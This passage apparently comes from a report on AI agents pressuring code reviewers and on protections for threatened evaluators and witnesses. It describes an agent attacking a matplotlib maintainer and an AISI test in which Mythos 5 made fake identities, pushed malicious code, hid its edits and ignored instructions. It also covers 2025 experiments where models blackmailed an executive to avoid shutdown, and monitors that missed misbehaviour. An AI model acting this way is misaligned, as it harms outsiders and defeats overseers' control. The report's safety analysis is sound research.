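The best evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity on GitHub, the platform that hosts matplotlib's code. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person is very unlikely to have typed everything, but the operator could have sent one angry instruction shortly before the attack. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, so it would be unfair to treat the line as a confession, but no one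 can verify what the operator told the agent.

Even the 75% leaves open whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the personality file or the agent added them while editing it. The operator says they do not know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared.

Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation hardly matters, because harassment is now easy either way. That is true for the next target, but the explanation matters a great deal for preventing a repeat. If the operator ordered the attack, the obvious remedy is to punish the operator. If nobody ordered it, developers also need to find out why their models do this without being told to.

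### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 agent actions, across 10 of the 122 runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

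| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, researched the maintainers, and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one false account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

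The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

AISI admits that its own choices contributed to this. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the runs live.

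These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The five other models never did so in 44 runs, whereas about nine violations would be expected at Mythos 5's rate. Some of these models may have lacked the skill to break the limits, which would make the result less reassuring.

### Replaying the attack

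AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-ups in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator generated the internet's responses, so the replays could not affect anyone outside.

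After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked directly, saying the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An overseer therefore can't learn much by asking an agent how it will treat a reviewer. Five of the other six models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

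Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had no access to the training records that might confirm it.

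Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same nine runs. The company called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This was harsher than its first judgement of similar incidents in its own tests. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

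### Blackmail experiments in 2025 and newer tests

Researchers had seen models pressure an overseer before, but only in staged tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managing email for an invented company read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

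In simulated tests by Anthropic, AI models blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. As Anthropic acknowledged, the scenarios were contrived, because the emails gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to keep running.

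These models are now old, and the most relevant recent tests measure whether models deceive or attack outsiders, not whether they use blackmail. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight newer models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Creating a false identity and influencing a human reviewer counted as earlier stages of such an attempt.

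| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
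| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might do much worse. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on why. Anthropic credits better training. AISI found that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 expressed that suspicion in only 2% of runs. AISI is right to be cautious, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might not behave well when a real maintainer refuses its code.

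The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of a different incident, where the task had no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% or less. Neither set of figures is a good estimate of how often an agent will attack a reviewer in ordinary use.

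### Role-play, test artefacts and real dispositions

The matplotlib agent may have been playing the character described in its personality file, a proud programmer who does not back down. An indignant article about a rejection fits that character. Someone could check this by running the same model many times with and without the file's combative lines, though they would first need to know which of the operator's several models wrote the post. If the attacks disappeared without those lines, the operator could have prevented the incident by removing them.

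The blackmail in the 2025 scenario may be a test artefact, meaning behaviour that comes from the design of a test and would rarely occur outside it, because the scenario left the model so few options. But in the same study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test, which counts against the idea that the models were simply going along with an obvious fiction.

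A real disposition should persist when the setting changes. The evidence of such a disposition is strongest for Mythos 5, which targeted real people, kept attacking as the researchers added evidence that the maintainer was real, and behaved similarly in Anthropic's separate incident. It seems disposed to finish a hacking task whatever is in the way, including a person, but none of this suggests a grudge against reviewers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is probably right about malicious code, but the matplotlib agent was only meant to fix bugs, and it still attacked the person who stopped it.

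### What changes when the pressure comes from an agent

An AI agent can make it profitable to pressure reviewers when doing the same work by hand would lose money. Suppose a person needs four hours, worth $100, to research a maintainer and write an attack, and the attack has a 2% chance of getting a code change accepted that is worth $500 to that person. The expected return is $10, so someone who cares only about money would not do it. If an agent can do the same work for $2, attacking after every refusal becomes profitable. Five hundred attacks would cost $1,000 and bring in about $5,000. The operator in the matplotlib case does not seem to have wanted this, but another operator could.

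An agent can also pose as several people at once. A human faking support for a proposal has to write in different voices and remember who said what, which agents do easily. Agents can also pass their identities on to other agents. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Punishment has little effect on the agent. A company that dismisses a whistleblower can lose money in court, and a journalist who invents a quotation can lose their career, but an agent has no money or career of its own to lose. If a platform bans its account, it may be able to open another. Any deterrent therefore has to target the operator or the developer.

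Model providers may not see enough of an agent's activity to act. The operator in the matplotlib case switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. One provider might have handled the research on Shambaugh and another the drafting, and neither request might have looked alarming by itself. OpenClaw also works with open models that run on a personal computer, where no company can switch them off.

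Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect, because investigators can rerun an agent's decisions if someone has kept its records. Järviniemi and colleagues could return Mythos 5 to the moment before the attack, change one fact and watch what it did, dozens of times. Nobody can do that with a person accused of retaliation, though it would be very useful to a court trying to establish an employer's motive.

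Volunteers are poorly placed to withstand this kind of pressure. If a volunteer maintainer rejects 200 submissions from agents in a month and 1% of those rejections lead to a public attack, the maintainer faces two attacks that month. Some maintainers might approve doubtful code or stop reviewing altogether. Shambaugh did neither, but he knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to publish his own account the same day. He expects the next thousand targets to be less prepared.

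### Defences

Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these requirements. Other defences depend on how a project reviews code or how an operator supervises an agent, but few of them have been tested against a real agent.

| Defence | Evidence from agents so far |
|---|---|
| Operator liability | None from these cases |
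| Traceable identity | None from these cases |
| Platform takedown | GitHub used it after AISI's incident |
| More than one reviewer | Indirect, from AISI's incident |
| Anonymous reviewers | None from these cases |
| Logging and monitoring | Anthropic tested monitors on past incidents |
| Explicit instructions | AISI tested them in simulation |

**Operator liability.** The matplotlib agent's account posted an argument against blaming operators, saying that they can correct an agent only after it misbehaves and cannot discipline it as a boss would. This argument is poor because employers are often liable for what their staff do at work without having ordered it, and an operator can switch an agent off, which is more control than any employer has. A negligence rule would require the target to show what the operator knew and did, and the operator holds most of that evidence. If operators were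 strictly liable for whatever their agents publish, Shambaugh's estimates of 75%, 20% and 5% would no longer matter to the claim. Strict liability could discourage harmless hobby projects, so a legislature might limit it to agents that can contact or write about strangers without approval.

In the United States, defamation liability would still leave a gap, because it normally requires a false statement of fact. The invented details about Shambaugh might qualify, but calling him insecure is probably an opinion.

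Liability is worth little if nobody can find the operator. A platform could keep a private register of who runs each agent, verify the names and release them on a court order. If an attack does $20,000 of damage and targets identify one operator in 20, operators can expect to pay $1,000 per attack. If the register let targets identify one in two, that would rise to $10,000. Targets would also have less need to investigate for themselves. Shambaugh found clues to his attacker's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

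Mythos 5 posed as human users, so a register of agents would include those declared by honest operators but miss accounts like the ones it used. Catching those accounts would require platforms to verify everyone, including whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. A reasonable compromise would be to require verification only for accounts that submit or approve code.

After AISI reported its incident, GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken the site's terms, and helped to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This was useful, but it came after the maintainer had resisted the pressure. Takedowns can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the matplotlib agent's account so that the public would have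 a record. Platforms could instead hide an attack from ordinary visitors and keep a copy for the target and investigators.

Requiring a second reviewer makes pressure less likely to succeed. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 1%. An agent would probably show both the same false endorsement, so the true figure would be between 1% and 10%. In AISI's incident, a member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment. But that incident also involved a false reviewer, so a project has to choose its second reviewer itself and ignore approvals from strangers.

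The matplotlib agent needed a reviewer's name to build its story around. A project could withhold that name by announcing refusals from a shared account and letting only other maintainers see who the reviewer was. But contributors would find it harder to spot a biased reviewer, and volunteers often want public credit for their work. Using the shared account only for refusals to agents would avoid most of these drawbacks.

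An operator can record every message that an agent sends to someone who may reject its work, and hold back any that mention that person's character or private life. The log has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it, since Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during the attack on Hugging Face. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own earlier incidents, those that watch an agent live and can block it caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor should therefore give more weight to what an agent does than to its explanation. However, Anthropic's monitors were looking for sabotage and reckless hacking, and might not detect a polite lie to a reviewer.

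Telling an agent to leave outsiders alone takes almost no effort. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample without such an instruction and in 12% of samples with one. Because there were only 25 samples, the true rate with the instruction could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. AISI put the instruction in the agent's summary, and putting it in the original task might work better. Every operator should include one, but a maintainer can't tell whether they did.

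Most of these defences depend on a responsible operator or developer, but the matplotlib agent's operator barely supervised it, and its several model providers each saw only part of its work. GitHub was better placed because it could see every comment the account made there, whichever model wrote it. GitHub could warn maintainers when an account responds to refusals by arguing with one reviewer after another, or when several new accounts are created to praise the same change. It could not have stopped the agent from posting an attack to a blog elsewhere.

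## Witness protection and defence against threats of harm

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could damage his reputation but could not come to his home. People angry about AI have gone further. On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported that a federal complaint alleges he meant to kill Altman and carried a document naming other AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty. On 12 April somebody fired a gun at Altman's house, though it is unclear whether Altman was the target.

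### Threats against AI company staff

Ordinary employees have faced threats too. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack people at its San Francisco offices, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes later incidents, drawing on records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April 2026, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it. He said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt or arrested. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly posted a threat to skin its employees'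 children.

The published details do not suggest that anyone was targeted for reporting, testing or auditing something, and the cases do not involve outside evaluators, content moderators or users angry about a model change. This is weak evidence that people in these roles are safe, because police records about two large companies would not show a threat sent to a freelance researcher at home. Death threats were not rare among the whistleblowers from other fields whom Beri and Baker studied.

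### How the Witness Security Program works

The strongest protection the US government offers is the federal Witness Security Program, which moves endangered witnesses and gives them new identities. Congress authorised it in 1970 to help prosecute organised crime. Suppose the hypothetical tester is due to testify against executives who misled investors about the dangerous model, and strangers have threatened to kill her. The Justice Department's *Witness Security* guidance for prosecutors and the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* set out what would happen:

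1. A prosecutor applies on her behalf. Her testimony must be essential to a specific case, and she must have testified to a grand jury or otherwise committed herself to testifying. Helping investigators as an informant is not enough.
2. The US Marshals Service, which runs the programme for witnesses outside prison, interviews her. She and every other adult in her household who would move with her take psychological tests.
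3. Officials assess in writing how dangerous she might be to her new neighbours, and consider whether they could get similar evidence elsewhere. If the danger outweighs the need for her testimony, they must turn her down.
4. She pays any debts a court has ordered her to pay, or arranges to, and sorts out child custody.
5. She signs an agreement to testify, commit no crimes, avoid being recognised and keep officials informed of her address.
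6. The Marshals move her and her family. They can provide new identity documents, housing, living expenses and help finding a job. Even the prosecutor does not learn where she lives.

In an emergency, the Marshals can protect a witness before the written assessment and the agreement are complete, but they must interview her first. Until they take over, the agency investigating the case is responsible for her safety.

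A witness threatened by strangers who hate AI in general might well not qualify for the witness protection programme. The attorney general must find that someone is likely to commit a violent crime or an obstruction offence against her "with respect to that proceeding", and these threats may have nothing to do with the trial. The programme accepts witnesses in some civil and administrative cases, but it does not cover an evaluator who is threatened after publishing a report.

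Even if she qualified, she would probably refuse. An AI researcher's career depends on papers, colleagues and a reputation tied to her real name, and she could hardly keep any of them under a new identity. Many of the programme's witnesses have had less to lose. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that 555 of the 761 witnesses who entered in fiscal years 1979 and 1980 already had federal arrest records.

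The programme is also small and expensive. It protected about 19,250 people, including relatives, from 1971 to 2024, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security*. The total was 17,108 in 2003, so the programme has since taken in about 100 people a year. For fiscal year 2026, the Justice Department lists $90.4 million for the Marshals' work on the programme. The department's *Fees and Expenses of Witnesses* lists a separate $47.6 million for housing, living costs, new identities and similar expenses. This money also supports people who entered in earlier years, so it does not give a cost per newcomer.

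### What the safety record shows

The U.S. Marshals Service says that no participant "following program guidelines" has been harmed or killed while under its active protection. If accurate, this is an impressive record for people with such dangerous enemies. But it excludes participants who broke the rules (for example, by visiting home), people who had left the programme, and witnesses whom officials turned away.

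Outsiders have had trouble checking it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *United States Marshals Service Administration of the Witness Security Program* (2005) reported that the programme's computer system could not supply reliable data on participants' deaths. The auditors confirmed one security breach caused by the Marshals, who had moved two participants to the same city, where they recognised each other in a convenience store. Neither was harmed. The auditors could neither confirm nor refute other allegations that the Marshals had caused breaches, because the case files were in such poor condition. The system may have improved in the two decades since.

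Of 168 participants who answered a questionnaire for the audit, 153 said the security measures were adequate and 133 said they would have entered the programme again. However, the Marshals wrote the questionnaire and chose the 300 people who received it.

### The crimes of tampering and retaliation

Federal criminal law covers far more people than the programme does. Section 1512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids tampering, which means trying to stop or change what a witness or informant will say. Someone who uses threats or corrupt persuasion to influence testimony, or to keep evidence of a federal offence from a federal investigator, faces up to 20 years in prison. Harassing a person into not reporting such an offence carries up to three years in prison. The law applies even if no case is under way. An executive who threatened to ruin the tester unless she kept evidence of securities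 fraud from the FBI could therefore be guilty before any investigation began.

Section 1513, *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for injuring a person or damaging their property in revenge for testimony, or threatening to do so. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added a broader offence with a maximum sentence of 10 years. It applies to anyone who, intending to retaliate, harms a person in any way, including by interfering with their job or livelihood, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence.

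This offence protects "any person", so it can help people whom employment law leaves out. If an evaluator told the FBI about a possible computer crime at a developer, and the developer cut off the evaluator's access in revenge, the executives responsible could in principle go to prison. But a prosecutor would have to prove their intent beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The information reported must also be truthful, which may exclude someone who was honestly mistaken.

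The larger gap is in who must receive the information. The U.S. Code (1996) defines a law enforcement officer as a federal official, or someone acting for the federal government, with authority over preventing, investigating or prosecuting offences, so a state attorney general does not normally count. The table shows how this applies to the people who check AI developers.

| What the person does | Protection under sections 1512 and 1513 |
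|---|---|
| An employee tells the FBI about possible securities fraud | Yes, including against dismissal |
| An employee tells the FBI about a dangerous but legal release | No, because there is no federal offence |
| An employee tells California's attorney general about a breach of SB 53 | No, because both the law and the official belong to the state |
| An evaluator testifies to Congress | Against threats meant to change the testimony, and against violence afterwards, but not against losing access afterwards |
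| A researcher publishes a flaw, or reports it only to the developer | No |
| A moderator bans an angry user | No |

The table includes Congress because tampering law covers hearings held by Congress and federal agencies, as the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Processes* explains. Ordinary laws against threats, stalking and assault still protect everyone in the table, but they do little about a lost job or a cancelled account.

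Prosecutors do not often use the tampering statute. TRAC's *Tampering with a witness, victim, or an informant*, a page of federal court statistics, shows 56 prosecutions and 12 convictions in the first six months of fiscal year 2026. Some of those may not concern threats to witnesses, since section 1512 also covers destroying documents. When there is a federal criminal case, government lawyers can also ask a judge to order someone to stop harassing a witness, which is quicker than a prosecution.

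### Smaller measures and what they cost

Most people who receive threats need some protection short of relocation. The federal government has one such measure for witnesses, the Emergency Witness Assistance Program, which pays for transport, temporary housing and childcare for up to 30 days. The Justice Department describes it as help for people who might otherwise not testify because they feel threatened. States, employers or charities provide other measures, or people pay for them from their own savings.

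| Measure | Cost to the person | Cost to the credibility of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Address confidentiality | Slower post and more paperwork | None |
| Removal of personal data | A fee or many hours, repeated as the data reappear | None, unless the person also deletes relevant records |
| Emergency housing | Up to a month away from home | Small |
| Paid security | Very high, with a loss of privacy | Small, if a neutral party pays |
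| Legal defence fund | Some loss of privacy when applying | Depends on the donors |
| Counselling | Fees and time | Small, unless the records reach a court |
| Anonymous testimony | No public credit, and no chance to answer critics openly | Often large |

Many US states run address confidentiality programmes, which give a person a substitute address for public records and forward their post. They mainly serve victims of domestic violence and stalking, so a threatened researcher may not be eligible. Joining such a programme and removing personal data from the companies that sell it both work only if the information is not yet widely known, so they are best done before a report becomes public. A witness should avoid deleting her old messages at the same time, because opposing lawyers could accuse her of destroying evidence.

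Paid security quickly becomes unaffordable. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, one guard around the clock costs about $526,000 a year. The Justice Department says a properly staffed protective detail needs 20 deputy marshals, and it has asked for $22.9 million for three such details, or about $7.6 million each.

Legal defence funds are cheaper and probably more useful, since a lawyer can object to a subpoena, ask for a restraining order and deal with the police. But opponents will ask who paid. OpenAI justified its subpoenas to nonprofit critics largely by citing their undisclosed funders. That argument would be somewhat stronger against a fund backed by a developer's rival, even if the rival never mentioned the case. The fund can weaken it by publishing the names of its large donors and by paying for a lawyer regardless of what the person decides to say.

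Counselling helps people endure months of abuse, and federal courts generally keep a therapist's records private. But someone who sues for emotional distress can lose that privacy, and the other side may use the records to portray her as unreliable. A similar problem arises in the Witness Security Program, where prosecutors review psychological reports for material that the defence is entitled to see.

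Anonymity weakens testimony more than other protective measures do. Defendants in American criminal trials have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a trial court violated this right by letting the main prosecution witness withhold his real name and address. A legislative committee or regulator has more freedom, and can check a witness's identity in private and keep the name from the public.

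How much anonymity weakens a tester's credibility also depends on what she reports. If she reports that a certain prompt produces a weapon recipe, another team can run the prompt without knowing who found it. If she says that her managers saw the results and released the model anyway, people need to know whether she was in the room. She could stay anonymous and still be believed if she provided the minutes of the meeting, but the company could then work out who had received them.

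### Many strangers instead of one gang

Relocation protects a witness from a particular group that is looking for her. It does much less against thousands of strangers who send abuse online, since they do not need to know where she lives and can send messages with almost no effort.

Suppose a safety researcher recommends retiring a chatbot that many people have grown attached to, her name gets out, and 5,000 users send her hostile messages. Two of them would attack her. A threat assessor who identifies both, but wrongly flags just 2% of the others, has a list of about 102 people, about 100 of whom would not attack her. The police can't charge people for being on that list, and nobody will pay to guard her for as long as anyone remains on it.

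A company can at least keep such a list. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "persons of interest" over time, and several people involved in incidents it reported to the police were already on its list. According to The American Prospect, the company now routinely reports threats to police departments around the country. The magazine also cites a San Francisco Standard report that Anthropic told the police about a man because of something he had told Claude. A specific threat would justify telling the police. But if Anthropic's list is anything like the one in the example, most people on it are merely angry, and some may be critics with a fair complaint. A red-teamer who tests how a model responds to violent requests would also have reason to worry.

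Company protection is least reliable for a whistleblower. OpenAI's security team, for example, questioned the three safety researchers the company later dismissed. An employee who reports a threat to a team like that may have to give her phone to people who also want to know whom she has been talking to. If the company fires her, she probably loses its protection the day her name appears in the news. Developers could partly fix this by paying an outside firm to protect staff, barring the firm from sharing what it learns, and continuing the protection for a year after staff leave.

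The government has limited capacity to fill the gap. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the U.S. Marshals Service’s Judicial Security Activities*, the Marshals lacked the resources and threat detection they needed to protect even judges. The number of separate protective details they run has risen from one or two a year to between five and nine, and they have had to take staff from other work to staff them. A researcher who has received abusive messages is unlikely to get priority over a judge or a senior official.

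### When the government applies the pressure

All federal protection depends on the Justice Department. A prosecutor must sponsor the witness, and the attorney general or a few senior officials decide whether to admit her. Under the U.S. Code, she cannot sue for damages if they refuse. They may end her protection if she seriously breaches her agreement or gave false information about it, but they must tell her why. The programme has a grievance procedure, but no court can review the decision to end protection.

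Government-run witness protection may be tolerable when the danger comes from a gang and the government wants a conviction, but it is a poor arrangement for someone whose findings embarrass the government, such as an evaluator who reports that a model used by a federal agency is unsafe. During the Claude Fable 5 dispute, the Trump administration labelled a security researcher a radical. Someone in her position would be unwise to accept a new identity from the same officials, because they would know her new name and could require her to report her address.

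Officials can be charged with tampering and retaliation like anyone else, but federal prosecutors must bring the charges. They generally have five years to do so, so a later administration could prosecute. That might deter a cautious official, but it would not help the evaluator in the meantime.

She would have to rely on protection that the Justice Department does not control. A judge can seal her address in a court file, a state can give her a substitute address, and a private fund can pay her lawyer. Where the law allows, she could also give copies of her evidence to a congressional committee and to colleagues abroad before publishing. Silencing her would then no longer suppress the finding, though people could still threaten her.
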